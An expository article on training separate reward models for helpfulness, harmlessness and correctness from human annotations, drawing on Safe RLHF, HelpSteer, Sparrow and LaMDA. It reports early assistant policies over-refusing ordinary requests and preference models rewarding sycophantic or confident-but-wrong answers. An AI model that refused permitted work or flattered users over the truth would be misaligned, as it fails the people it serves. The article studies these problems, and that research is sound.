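# Learning separate evaluators for several criteria from human annotations

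## What a learned evaluator is and why one score may not be enough

A learned evaluator is a model that reads a prompt and an answer and returns a number for how good the answer is. Developers of language models need such numbers because much of what people want from an answer, such as tact, relevance or the absence of harm, has no formula. People can usually tell which of two answers is better, but they cannot read every answer a model produces during training. So developers collect a limited number of human judgements, train an evaluator to predict them, and use it to score new answers. An evaluator may score overall quality or a single criterion, such as helpfulness, harmlessness or correctness.

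Most of these evaluators come out of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025; current edition September 2026) divides the method into three steps. Developers first train a language model that can follow a user's questions. They then collect human preferences and use them to train a reward model, an evaluator whose score serves as the reward when another model is trained. Finally, they train the language model, now called the policy, to write answers that score well. RLHF drew much of the field's attention in early 2023, just after the release of ChatGPT. It is now one part of a longer process that also includes training on example answers and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which suits tasks where a program can check the result. The learned score is used for tasks that a program cannot check,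 and Lambert calls it "at best a proxy" for what developers want.

### From comparisons to scores

The basic unit of data is the preference pair, which consists of two answers to one prompt and a record of which one the annotator chose. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) gave the method a form that later projects followed. The OpenAI team showed annotators a Reddit post with two summaries, asked which was better, and released 64,832 of these comparisons. Their reward model was a language model that could already write summaries, with an added head, a small output layer that turns the network's internal features into one number. An earlier project, *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), had asked annotators to pick the best of four answers, which spreads the effort of reading the prompt over more answers.

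Nobody tells the network what number a summary deserves. It has to find numbers that fit the choices, and the link between the two is the Bradley-Terry model, the assumption that the chance of preferring one answer depends on the difference between two scores:

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here r(A) is the score of answer A, and the sigmoid function turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. If A scores 1.2 and B scores 0.2, the difference is 1 and the predicted chance that an annotator prefers A is about 0.73. Equal scores give 0.5, and a difference of 3 gives about 0.95. Training adjusts the network to make the annotators' actual choices as probable as possible.

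Only the difference enters the formula. Scores of 101.2 and 100.2 would also give 0.73. The added amount can even vary from prompt to prompt, since both answers in a pair respond to the same prompt and the addition cancels. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) builds a whole training method on this cancellation. It rewrites the reward in terms of the policy's own probabilities plus a term that depends on the prompt alone; the prompt term drops out of the Bradley-Terry formula, and developers can then train the policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. (Multiplying is another matter. Doubling both scores in the example would raise 0.73 to 0.88.)

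A score of this kind therefore has no natural zero. Stiennon and colleagues set one by shifting the scores so that the human-written reference summaries averaged 0. Training a policy doesn't require a zero, because two reward functions that differ only by a prompt-dependent amount lead to the same best policy, a result restated in *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024). The missing zero is a problem when a developer wants to know whether an answer is acceptable at all, since the better of two dangerous answers may still get a score that looks acceptable.

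### What developers do with the score

In policy training, the policy writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. Because the reward model is only an approximation fitted to a limited sample of text, Stiennon and colleagues subtracted a penalty from the score:

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β · log[π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)]

In this formula, x is the prompt, y is the answer, π(y|x) is the probability the current policy gives that answer, and π₀(y|x) is the probability it gave before reinforcement learning began. If an answer has become much more probable, the logarithm is large and the reward shrinks. Averaged over the policy's own answers, the log ratio is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another, and β sets how much the reward falls per unit of divergence.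 The penalty stops the policy from settling on one narrow kind of answer. It also keeps the policy's text close to the reward model's training data, where the scores are somewhat trustworthy. With this recipe, a policy of 1.3 billion parameters produced summaries that people preferred to the human-written references 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times larger trained only to imitate reference summaries.

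There is less agreement about how heavy the penalty should be. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, set the coefficient at 0.001 and suspected that they could have left the penalty out. Their policies typically stayed below a divergence of 100, so the penalty lowered the score by at most about 0.1. Their main prompt set for reinforcement learning held about 506,000 prompts, most of them written by a language model, which was too many for a person to do the scoring.

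The other use of a score needs no further training. In best-of-n selection, a developer draws n answers to the same prompt from an unchanged model, scores them all and keeps the highest. Stiennon and colleagues, who tried values of n up to 512, computed how far this moves the output from the original model. The KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, which comes to 1.2 for n = 8 and 5.2 for n = 512, while their final reinforcement-trained policies had moved by 14 and 18. Best-of-n therefore changes the output relatively little, but it takes a lot of computation, since at n = 512 the model generates 511 summaries that are discarded for every new prompt.

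### Criteria that pull apart

All of this assumes that "better" means one thing, which is doubtful even for summarisation. One Reddit post in the OpenAI data came from a bride who dreaded shopping for a wedding dress because her mother had left when she was fourteen. The first summary said she was unsure whether to try on dresses at all, which she never wrote, but it also covered her worries about her bridal party. The second reported only her fear of crying and offending her future mother-in-law, which was accurate but missed her main point. Four annotators chose the first summary and three chose the second. Stiennon and colleagues picked this case to show accuracy and coverage in conflict, so it can't show how common such conflicts are. It does show a limit of preference pairs, which record which summary an annotator chose but not why. The same team also had annotators rate accuracy, coverage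 and coherence separately, but used those ratings to examine finished models and trained the reward model on the overall choices.

For general-purpose assistants the best-known list of criteria comes from Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, a paper from the AI company Anthropic. It asks that an assistant be helpful, honest and harmless:

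- Helpful: the assistant makes a clear attempt at the task, concisely, and asks for details that it lacks. Ideally it also redirects an ill-informed request.
- Honest: it gives accurate information and expresses the right degree of confidence, so that claims made with 80% confidence turn out correct 80% of the time.
- Harmless: it avoids offensive or discriminatory content and politely refuses to assist in dangerous acts, such as building a bomb.

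Askell and colleagues expected the best behaviour to be a compromise between helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, but conceded that the division is partly a matter of convenience. If being harmed is never in a person's interest and withholding a benefit counts as harm, then helpfulness and harmlessness reduce to a single criterion. They kept the two separate because active harm and withheld benefits are easier to tell apart in practice, and they gave honesty its own criterion because it seemed distinct enough to need monitoring. They also considered a fourth criterion, "handleable", meaning responsive to human instructions and feedback.

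Redefinition does not remove every conflict, however. If a user wants a bomb to use against other people, no assistant can serve both the user's interests and theirs, so any single score for the reply already reflects a choice between them.

### One model for two criteria

Bai and colleagues, also at Anthropic, tested two of these criteria, helpfulness and harmlessness, in practice. Their annotators chatted with a language model, usually one with 52 billion parameters, and saw two possible answers at each turn. In the helpfulness task, they asked the model for help and chose the more helpful and honest answer. In the harmlessness task, they tried to provoke bad behaviour, known as red-teaming, and chose the *more* harmful answer, which was then counted as the worse one. The first round produced 44,000 helpfulness comparisons and 42,000 harmlessness comparisons. Later rounds added another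 74,000 for helpfulness but only 2,000 for harmlessness.

Although the questions were separate, Bai and colleagues trained a single preference model, their name for a reward model, on the mixture of helpfulness and harmlessness data. To see how far the two criteria conflict, they also trained models on eleven different mixtures, from all helpfulness to all harmlessness in steps of 10%, with the total held at 42,000 comparisons. A model trained on only one kind of data did far worse than chance on the other. Random guessing would pick the right answer half the time, so a model that scores well below half has learned a preference that points the wrong way.

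Mixing the data largely solved this, and larger models did better. When Bai and colleagues gave harmlessness ten times its original weight in training, accuracy on helpfulness fell by 7.4% in the smallest model (13 million parameters) but only 1.5% in the largest (52 billion). They suggested that the model may first classify a conversation as ordinary or harmful and then score the answer by the matching standard. If they are right, the single score combines two evaluators and a step that chooses between them, and the developer can't adjust any of the three separately.

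The policies caused more trouble than the preference model. Early versions recommended therapy or professional help to users who expressed any displeasure. Bai and colleagues thought training had pushed harmlessness too far and helpfulness not far enough, because a flat refusal is easy to learn and earns an excellent harmlessness score, whereas helpfulness takes skill. Their annotators had also been marking the worst replies to harmful requests, which gave the model little evidence of what a thoughtful reply looks like. With only one score, the researchers adjusted the balance by including more helpfulness prompts in policy training, which partly solved the problem. Models have grown a good deal since 2022, but over-refusal is still a concern, and Lambert's 2026 edition has a section on it.

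Honesty suffered most under this arrangement, because annotators judged honesty and helpfulness with a single choice. On a separate set of test comparisons, the preference model's few confident mistakes all concerned honesty. In one, it scored a fluent but subtly wrong answer about the US presidential election much higher than one that plainly admitted not knowing. Anthropic's researchers had written the misleading answer, and the model had been trained only on machine-written text, so unfamiliarity may explain part of the error.

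### The case for separate evaluators, and the case against

*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2024), a project at Peking University, splits the annotation and the evaluators as well. It illustrates the reason with a user who asks for help becoming a serial killer. Answer A refuses. Answer B begins to comply, with remarks on planning, patience and a strong mental state. B is better on helpfulness alone, because it does what the user asked in an organised way, but A is better on harmlessness. An annotator who must give one overall label will presumably choose A, and the label doesn't show which criterion decided. A reward model trained on that label learns that this refusal beat this detailed, responsive answer, and has to learn from other examples that detail and responsiveness are usually good.

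Using separate labels for helpfulness and harmlessness gives each evaluator a consistent training signal. Dai and colleagues trained a reward model on the helpfulness labels and a cost model on the harmlessness labels. A cost model scores harm and is trained to give positive scores to harmful answers and negative scores to harmless ones. This training gives the scores a zero point, which comparisons alone cannot supply.

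Separating helpfulness from harmlessness also seems to make the annotators' work easier. The team had the answers from its first round labelled again with a single overall preference. Annotators agreed 61.65% of the time on the overall label, compared with 69.00% on helpfulness and 66.53% on harmlessness. When researchers inspected a tenth of the labels, they approved at least 90% of the separate ones and fewer than 80% of the overall ones. A policy trained on the overall labels became clearly more helpful but gained much less in harmlessness than the policy trained with two evaluators. These results come from one project and a model of 7 billion parameters, which was small even then, and two people still disagreed on about a third of the separate judgements. I therefore take the results to show only that the narrower questions were somewhat easier to answer.

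However, somebody has to combine the separate scores again, since policy training and best-of-n selection both need one verdict on each answer. Dai and colleagues criticize earlier systems with several evaluators, including Meta's Llama 2 with its two reward models, for depending on weights that developers set by hand. Their own combination rule adjusts the weight during training, but a person still chooses how much harm to tolerate. If a developer simply adds two scores with fixed weights, the result is again a single score. But the trade-off, which each annotator would settle privately when giving an overall label, is now in a formula that the developer can read and change without new annotation.

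Separate evaluators also make annotation more expensive, because every pair needs a judgement for each criterion. *Safe RLHF* also had annotators check every answer against 14 categories of harm. At the same price per judgement, a budget for 40,000 overall labels pays for only 20,000 pairs labelled on two criteria. The extra labels may be a waste of money where the criteria do not conflict. Bai and colleagues added summarisation comparisons to their helpfulness and harmlessness data and found that large preference models did as well on each kind of data as models trained on that kind alone. They concluded that the conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness was relatively unusual. A developer with a longer list of criteria would do well to test which ones conflict before paying to label them all.

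## Choosing the criteria and putting them to annotators

Before a developer can train an evaluator for each criterion, someone has to choose the criteria and turn each one into a question that annotators can answer. Several projects published their questions and guidelines between 2022 and 2024. Newer models have replaced the ones that wrote the answers being judged, so the rates at which those models misbehaved are out of date, but the forms of question are less so. An annotator can answer yes or no, give a grade on a scale, or choose between answers, and each form leaves some information unrecorded.

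### Where the criteria come from

Many criteria start from faults that developers notice in their own models. *LaMDA* (Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues, 2022) describes a family of conversational models at Google and three criteria for a good reply. The first, sensibleness, is whether a reply makes sense in context. It is too easy to satisfy on its own, because a program that answers every question with "I don't know" and every statement with "Ok" scores 70%. Earlier researchers had therefore added specificity, which a reply fails if it would fit many other conversations equally well. Better models could still satisfy both criteria with replies that were hardly worth reading, such as the advice to throw a ball by first picking it up and then throwing it. Thoppilan and colleagues added interestingness to catch such replies.

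Criteria for harm more often come from documents. LaMDA's list follows Google's published AI Principles and covers risks of harm (including medical and financial advice), unjust treatment of groups, and misinformation. In *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*, Glaese, McAleese and colleagues (2022) wrote rules for Sparrow, a DeepMind dialogue model that answers questions and can search the web. They took several helpfulness rules, such as avoiding needless repetition, from the failures of their starting model. That model seldom produced harmful text unless a user provoked it, so for harm they worked from published research on abusive language. An in-house legal expert helped word the rules on medical, legal and financial advice. The team ended with 23 rules, such as "Do not make statements which are threatening", each short enough for an annotator to understand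 on its own.

No list of specific rules is complete, and Glaese and colleagues did not claim that theirs was. They also wrote a general rule against harmful statements of any kind and asked people to make the model break it. At least 19 of the 566 resulting dialogues contained harms that none of the specific rules covered, all involving hazardous information or misinformation. That is a small share, but it suggests keeping one general question alongside the specific ones to find what the list omits.

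### Yes-or-no questions

For LaMDA's three quality criteria, crowdworkers held conversations of 14 to 30 turns with the model about anything they liked. Other crowdworkers then read each reply in context and marked "yes", "no" or "maybe" for each criterion: sensible, specific and interesting. Five people judged every reply, and it met a criterion if at least three of them marked "yes". The paper reports 6,400 dialogues with 121,000 turns but elsewhere gives 61,000 labelled turns, presumably because the annotators judged only the model's half of each conversation.

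Annotators answer the questions in order. If an annotator does not mark a reply as sensible, they skip the other two questions and the reply counts as neither specific nor interesting. If the reply is sensible but not specific, they skip the question about interest and the reply counts as not interesting. This saves work and prevents an irrelevant but witty reply from being labelled interesting. However, a "no" for interestingness can mean either that the annotator found the reply dull or that they never considered the matter because the reply had already failed an earlier question. An evaluator trained on the interestingness labels therefore learns to predict whether a reply is sensible, specific and interesting all at once, even though its score is called interestingness.

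The instructions add to the ambiguity because annotators are supposed to mark a factually wrong reply as not making sense and to answer "no" when in doubt. A "no" for sensibleness may therefore reflect confusion, a false claim or the annotator's uncertainty.

For harmlessness, which Google calls safety, the team collected 8,000 shorter conversations with 48,000 turns. Some were ordinary conversations, some dealt with subjects that the participants considered sensitive, and in others the participants tried to provoke a bad reply. Three annotators checked each reply against the list of harms. A reply passed only if, for every item on the list, at least two of them answered "no" when asked whether the reply was harmful in that way. A "maybe" therefore counts against the reply here too, which seems reasonable when the doubt is about harm.

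A yes-or-no label suits a rule that an answer either breaks or keeps, but it does not distinguish a mild breach from a severe one. An evaluator also needs enough breaches to learn from, and these are rare in ordinary conversation. Even with the provocations, LaMDA's annotators found 41,810 of 48,348 replies harmless and marked only 1,260, or 2.6%, as misinformation.

### Asking people to break a named rule

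Glaese and colleagues dealt with this shortage by asking people to look for breaches. In their adversarial probing task, a participant saw a single rule, for example that the model should make no assumptions about the user, and was told to hold a reasonable conversation that steered the model into breaking it. The same participant then rated whether the model had broken the rule, on a five-point scale from "definitely break" to "definitely follow". The team collected 14,576 of these dialogues and had each one rated on one or more rules. They used the ratings to train an evaluator that reads the text of the rule together with the dialogue.

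To test whether naming the rule helped, the team collected 1,078 further dialogues. About half targeted a specific rule, and the rest targeted the general rule against harm, with the specific rules listed as examples. Participants given a specific rule broke it more often than participants given the general one. The difference was particularly large for financial advice, which people seem not to think of as a harm even when it is listed as an example.

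The labels are less detailed than the task suggests. Before training, the team reduced the five grades to "break" and "follow" and discarded the "unsure" ratings. This removes noise, but it also removes borderline cases that might have helped an evaluator learn to distinguish breaking a rule from following it. Each label also covers a whole dialogue, so a "break" label doesn't identify which reply broke the rule.

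The number of labels also depended on how unpleasant they were to produce. Glaese and colleagues limited the amount of work on sensitive subjects and let participants skip any rule. They collected 4,302 ratings for the rule against claiming feelings or opinions and 284 for the rule against sexual aggression. An evaluator of severe harm can thus have the fewest labels for the most important cases, and Sparrow later did worse on the rules with less data. Participants reported a worse effect on well-being than from similar work without harmful language in only 12 of 533 surveys after probing tasks, although the people most likely to be upset may have skipped those tasks.

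### Questions of fact

Correctness poses another problem, because an annotator may not know the answer. For LaMDA, annotators first decided whether a reply made any claim about the outside world. If three annotators all knew the claim was true, the team treated it as common knowledge and checked no further. For other claims, annotators wrote down the search queries they would use to investigate, then edited the reply to include what they found, with links to web sources. Writing a correction takes more work than judging a reply, but it gives the model an example of what it should have written.

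Sparrow's annotators saw the model's search result next to its reply and answered two narrower questions, whether the reply was plausible and whether the quoted evidence supported it, without having to do their own research. But a false web page can support a false claim, and Glaese and colleagues point out that a plausible, supported reply is not necessarily correct. They noticed that Sparrow often found convincing search results for medical or financial answers, and even for stereotypes. An evaluator trained on these labels scores whether a reply matches its source, which is a useful substitute for correctness only if the source is reliable.

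### Ratings on a scale

HelpSteer, an open dataset from the chip company NVIDIA, uses grades. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *HelpSteer*, had trained models on an older open dataset and found some answers inaccurate, incoherent, oversimplified or too wordy. Their annotators therefore graded every answer from 0 to 4 on five criteria:

- Helpfulness: how useful the answer is overall.
- Correctness: whether the answer is free of factual errors and covers everything the prompt asked for.
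- Coherence: whether the answer is clear and consistent, without redundant repetition.
- Complexity: how demanding the language is, from words a child would understand (0) to those of an expert (4).
- Verbosity: how long-winded the answer is for the question asked, from as short as possible (0) to very wordy (4).

The guidelines describe every grade in words. For correctness, a 2 means the answer mixes right and wrong information, while a 3 means it is mostly accurate with little missing. For complexity and verbosity, a higher grade is not better or worse, since the right amount depends on the reader. In one of the guidelines' worked examples, the prompt asks for a two-sentence summary of a passage on blue light, and the answer just copies the passage's opening sentence. It gets 4 for coherence but 0 for helpfulness. It also gets 1 for correctness, although the copied sentence is true, because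 it leaves out nearly everything the summary needed. An evaluator trained on this criterion would therefore penalise omissions as well as errors, which is not clear from the criterion's name.

An NVIDIA model with 43 billion parameters wrote four answers to each of 10,459 prompts. About 200 annotators in the United States graded the answers after taking a course and a test with 35 sample answers. After quality checks, 37,120 graded answers remained. Wang and colleagues had annotators grade each answer on its own partly because this costs less than comparing every pair. Four answers need four sets of grades but would need six comparisons, and ten answers would need 45.

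Grading can also record that two answers are both useless, by giving each a 0, whereas a comparison loses this information. But grading depends on annotators agreeing on what a 3 means, and if two answers both get a 3, the data do not show which one the annotator preferred.

*HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) kept HelpSteer's five criteria and scale but changed the procedure. At least three people graded each answer, instead of one. Each prompt had two answers instead of four, to reduce the strain on annotators. Annotators graded the two answers one after the other, which added an element of comparison and made the grades more likely to reflect a large difference in quality. The guidelines gained tick boxes for particular faults, such as missing information or contradictions, a question about how confident the annotator was, and a pass-or-fail question on harm. The resulting dataset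 contains 21,362 answers to 10,681 prompts, graded by about 1,000 annotators.

### Criteria that measure nearly the same thing

HelpSteer grades every answer on every criterion, so its data also show how far the criteria overlap. The correlation between correctness and helpfulness was 0.8525, where 1 means that the two rise and fall exactly together. Squaring that number gives the share of the variation in helpfulness that correctness alone can account for, about 72.7%. Wang and colleagues report that correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity together account for 73.0%, so the last three add almost nothing to a prediction of helpfulness based on correctness.

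In HelpSteer2 the correlation between correctness and helpfulness rose to 0.943, so correctness alone accounts for about 89% of the variation in helpfulness. Wang and colleagues attribute the increase to better models, because when nearly every answer is coherent, helpfulness depends on accuracy. The definitions probably contribute too, since an answer that covers everything the prompt asked for will usually satisfy the person who asked.

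The additional labels are still useful. The HelpSteer team also trained models to write answers that match a requested set of grades, leaving out one criterion at a time. On a test in which GPT-4 marks answers from 1 to 10, the model trained with all five criteria scored 7.54, and those trained with four scored between 6.92 and 7.17. Controlling complexity and verbosity can also be useful in itself, since beginners and experts need different answers. But under guidelines like these, separate evaluators for helpfulness and correctness will probably give similar scores.

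A criterion can also become less useful over time. The average coherence grade rose from 3.30 in HelpSteer to 3.64 in HelpSteer2, out of a maximum of 4. If almost every answer gets full marks, the grades do little to distinguish better answers from worse ones. As models improve, developers have to revise the list of criteria.

### Comparisons on each criterion

Annotators who compare two answers don't have to decide what a score of 3 means. Meta's Llama 2 project (2023) collected comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness under separate guidelines. Annotators also recorded how much better the chosen answer was, in four grades from "significantly better" to "negligibly better / unsure", which preserves some of the detail lost when annotators only pick the better answer.

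For harmlessness, the Llama 2 annotators also labeled whether each answer was acceptable on its own. In 18% of the pairs only one answer was harmless, in 47% both were, and in 35% neither was. Without these labels, the comparisons in that last group would not have shown that even the preferred answer was harmful.

Peking University's *Safe RLHF* and its sister project BeaverTails ask about harm first and collect comparisons afterwards. Ji, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *BeaverTails*, describe the procedure in two stages:

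1. An annotator checks a question and its answer against 14 categories of harm, such as privacy violation, self-harm and animal abuse. The pair counts as harmless only if it carries no risk in any category. Because the annotator judges question and answer together, a responsible answer to a dangerous question can pass.
2. An annotator sees one question with several answers, each already labelled harmless or harmful, and ranks the answers twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness.

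When ranking responses by helpfulness, annotators must ignore harm altogether, so clear instructions for making methamphetamine, an example from Ji and colleagues, would rank high. This is an odd request, but it keeps the two criteria separate in the data.

The harmlessness ranking has to agree with the first-stage labels, so every harmless answer ranks above every harmful one. A cost model needs both the labels and the ranking, and this rule keeps them from contradicting each other. Annotators therefore only have to compare answers that carry the same label, though they can flag a label they think is wrong. Like any ranking, this one doesn't record how much worse one answer is than another, so a mildly rude answer and a guide to poisoning someone may be one place apart.

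The BeaverTails dataset has 333,963 harm labels, but they cover only 99,734 different question-answer pairs, because on average more than three people judged each pair. It also has 361,903 comparisons for each of the two criteria. The questions come from collections that people wrote to provoke harmful replies. A helpfulness evaluator trained on this dataset therefore learns mostly from answers to such questions, and it may be less reliable on ordinary requests, such as for a recipe or a cover letter.

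Separate annotation tasks can also produce conflicting labels. Besides the rule ratings, Sparrow's developers collected overall preferences by showing annotators several possible replies and asking them to pick the best one. Many of these annotators had never worked on the rule tasks. Glaese and colleagues suspect that they sometimes picked a reply without noticing that it broke a rule, in which case the preference evaluator would learn to reward what the rule evaluator learned to penalise. BeaverTails reduces this risk by showing the harm labels to the people who rank the replies.

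### Whether narrower questions help annotators

The most direct evidence comes from *Safe RLHF*, where annotators agreed more often on the separate questions about helpfulness and harmlessness than on the overall question. Agreement was about 69% for helpfulness and 67% for harmlessness, compared with 62% for the overall question. Two people choosing at random between two answers would agree about half the time, so these figures are about 19, 17 and 12 points above chance, and the relative improvement is larger than the raw percentages suggest.

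However, BeaverTails used the same kind of separate rankings and reported agreement rates of 62.39% for helpfulness and 60.91% for harmlessness, about the same as *Safe RLHF* found for its overall question. BeaverTails has no overall label for comparison, so separation may still have raised agreement there. Even so, agreement can vary between two closely related projects by as much as the gain that *Safe RLHF* attributes to separation.

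Agreement was much higher in the first stage of BeaverTails, where annotators agreed on 81.68% of the harmless-or-harmful labels. Random labelling in the same proportions would have produced about 51%. Checking against a written list may be easier than ranking several answers, especially when the answers are similar. If so, the form of the question matters at least as much as separating the criteria.

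Sparrow's developers made a cleaner comparison by having annotators judge the same dialogues against both specific harm rules and a general one. The developers then combined the specific judgements into a single verdict on whether the model had broken any of those rules, and measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 at chance level and 1 when everyone agrees. Alpha was 0.53 for the specific rules and 0.37 for the general one. This supports dividing harm into concrete rules, but it doesn't test whether helpfulness and harmlessness should be separate. Agreement also varied between the specific rules, and was low on subtle ones such as the rule against microaggressions.

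HelpSteer2 shows how much annotator agreement can change while the list of criteria stays the same. Wang and colleagues measured agreement with a weighted Cohen's kappa, which is 0 at chance level and 1 for perfect agreement, and penalises large differences in grade more than small ones.

| Stage | Helpfulness | Correctness | Coherence | Complexity | Verbosity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First collection | 0.465 | 0.472 | 0.169 | 0.293 | 0.342 |
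| After improvements | 0.706 | 0.715 | 0.387 | 0.416 | 0.536 |
| After final filtering | 0.791 | 0.793 | 0.428 | 0.427 | 0.548 |

Some of the improvement came from clearer instructions on points that had confused annotators, such as how to grade helpfulness when the prompt was unclear. Much of the rest came from choosing which annotations to keep. When the first three annotators differed by more than two points on helpfulness, two more graded the answer, and the team kept the three sets of grades that were closest together. It also removed the annotations of people who often disagreed with others, then dropped about 10% of the samples because their helpfulness grades were still too far apart. In all, the team discarded about half of the annotations. Part of the rise in kappa therefore follows automatically from removing disagreement, and some of the discarded grades may have reflected a careful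 minority view.

Annotators can agree and still be wrong. They may share a false belief, which LaMDA's rule would count as common knowledge if three annotators were confident about it. A narrow question can also lead them to take the same shortcut, such as treating every refusal as harmless. High agreement shows that a question has a repeatable answer, but not that the answer measures the criterion the developer had in mind.

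A better check compares annotators with a reference. Four specialists at Google judged 100 LaMDA conversations for harm and justified each judgement from the written objectives, which gave the team answers to check the crowdworkers against. Sparrow's developers wrote test items with clear answers and kept data only from people who got at least 75% of them right. The inspections in *Safe RLHF*, which approved more of the separate labels than of the overall ones, provide the same kind of evidence. These checks can catch an annotator who has misunderstood the guidelines, but if the guidelines define a criterion badly, an annotator who follows them will still pass.

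## Errors and biases in what annotators record

An annotator who understands what correctness means may still mark a false answer as correct because it is confidently written. Some errors are random slips, and an evaluator can tolerate many of them. Suppose 80% of annotators would prefer answer A to answer B, and slips then reverse a fifth of all labels. A still wins 68% of the recorded comparisons (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2), so the evaluator can still rank the two answers correctly. Under the Bradley-Terry model, though, the difference between their scores shrinks from 1.39 to 0.75. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024) swapped the chosen and rejected answers in a growing share of pairs from four datasets. The reward models did about as well as before until 30–40% of the labels were reversed, although they became less confident.

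Errors that consistently go in one direction are more serious than random ones. If annotators regularly overrate confident answers, collecting more of their labels teaches the evaluator that preference more precisely.

### One impression for every criterion

An annotator who dislikes an answer may mark it down on criteria where nothing is wrong with it. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) tested for this with 900 outputs, most of them from four language models. Crowdworkers marked whether each output contained any of ten kinds of error, such as factual mistakes, self-contradiction, repetition or needless refusal. A separate group rated overall quality from 1 to 5.

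The researchers also included answers that the same model had written for a different prompt. Such an answer is irrelevant, but it is no more likely than any other to be false or self-contradictory. Annotators rated it below the other answer in the pair more than 97% of the time, so they were paying attention. However, they also marked it more often as factually wrong and self-contradictory, even though their instructions told them to judge facts regardless of the request. They did not mark it more often for repetition or refusal. Hosking and colleagues suspect that people form a quick opinion of the whole answer and then find errors to match. An evaluator of correctness trained on these labels would partly learn to score relevance.

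The HelpSteer datasets can't show this effect as directly, because annotators graded all five criteria on the same answers and some criteria really are correlated. Still, annotators didn't give every criterion the same grade. From HelpSteer to HelpSteer2, the correlation between helpfulness and correctness rose to 0.94, but the correlation of helpfulness with coherence fell from 0.63 to 0.50, with complexity from 0.24 to 0.18, and with verbosity from 0.26 to 0.06.

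The correlation of 0.94 between correctness and helpfulness grades is still suspiciously high. After filtering, the agreement between two HelpSteer2 annotators was about 0.79 for each criterion. If each published grade is an average over three people, the Spearman-Brown formula, a standard estimate of how reliable averages are, predicts that two separate panels of three would agree on correctness with a correlation of about 0.92. Grades for two different criteria should not correlate more strongly than two panels' grades for the same criterion, unless each annotator's general impression moves both grades together. This is only a hint, because the margin is small and the calculation is rough. A developer could test it properly by giving each criterion to different annotators, but more people would then have to read every answer.

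### Confident, long and polished answers

Hosking and colleagues also tested whether tone affects judgements of fact. They collected 1,500 outputs from models told to write authoritatively or cautiously, and in complex or simple language, and hid these instructions from the annotators. Separate groups of crowdworkers judged the errors, the overall quality and the tone, and the researchers carefully checked 300 examples for each kind of error.

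Crowdworkers missed factual errors that the researchers caught, and they missed more of them in assertive answers. They thought cautious answers contained more factual errors than ordinary ones, whereas the researchers found fewer, apparently because cautious answers were shorter and made fewer claims. The researchers were not neutral judges, since they knew what they were testing, but the direction of the result is plausible because noticing a confident tone is easier than checking a fact.

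Overall ratings had the same weakness. Refusals lowered them the most, and factual errors lowered them much less. Overall quality correlated with assertiveness (0.68) and complexity (0.53), although better answers may just sound more assertive.

Developers have since replaced the models in this experiment, but similar errors also appear in newer data. In *First-Order In-Context Shapley*, Song, Watson and colleagues (2026) examined 8,433 HelpSteer2 answers with the top grade for helpfulness. They looked for answers that made a language model worse at predicting other top-rated answers when given to it as an example. They then paired each one with a similar answer that had a low grade, and asked Gemini 3.1 Pro, a Google model, whether the two shared the same flaw. Gemini found a shared flaw in 18 of 70 pairs, compared with 4 of 70 in a random control group. The flaws included invented citations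 and wrong calendar dates. Song and colleagues suggest that annotators favour fluent, well-formatted text even when it is false, but they did not test this explanation separately.

Answer length seems to affect helpfulness grades in the HelpSteer datasets less than is commonly assumed. The correlation between an answer's length in characters and its grade was 0.20 in HelpSteer and 0.08 in HelpSteer2, so length could account for about 4% of the variation in grades in the first dataset and less than 1% in the second. Not all of that is bias, because a longer answer may contain more of what the user needs. But annotators could still prefer the longer of two otherwise equal answers, even though the correlation across all answers is weak.

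Asking annotators for their reasons helps only a little in detecting bias. In *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), annotators explained each choice in writing and a language model classified the explanations. About 90% mentioned something close to the HelpSteer criteria, 5.9% mentioned style and 1.4% mentioned similarity to the prompt, such as agreement with the user. The low figures for style and similarity may mean that guidelines telling people to focus on substance worked, but a person misled by a confident tone is unlikely to give the tone as a reason.

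### Answers that agree with the reader

An answer can also win approval by agreeing with the user. Researchers call this sycophancy when it comes at the expense of accuracy or good advice. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) looked for a source of sycophancy in HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public dataset of helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons. They had GPT-4 compare 15,000 pairs of helpfulness answers on 23 features, such as truthfulness, empathy and assertiveness. A statistical model using these features correctly predicted the annotator's choice 71.3% of the time, about as often as a 52-billion-parameter preference model trained on the same data.

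Agreement with the user's beliefs was consistently among the features that best predicted which answer annotators chose, though no single feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points. Truthfulness also made an answer more likely to be chosen. Users are often right, so this analysis doesn't show that the annotators were wrong.

The same team therefore wrote prompts in which a user stated one of 266 misconceptions. For each, five crowdworkers chose between an answer that persuasively agreed and one that corrected the user and explained why. They usually preferred the correction, but less reliably when the misconception was harder to recognise. The crowdworkers did not hold the mistaken beliefs and could not use the internet, so the experiment mostly measured whether people can spot a persuasive falsehood. The test was also hard because the researchers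 had picked each sycophantic answer as the highest-scoring of 4,096 attempts.

An evaluator can inherit annotators' bias toward sycophantic answers. The preference model behind Claude 2, which learned helpfulness from human labels, preferred the sycophantic answer to the full correction for 45% of the hardest misconceptions. Across all misconceptions, it preferred the sycophantic answer to a correction without an explanation 95% of the time.

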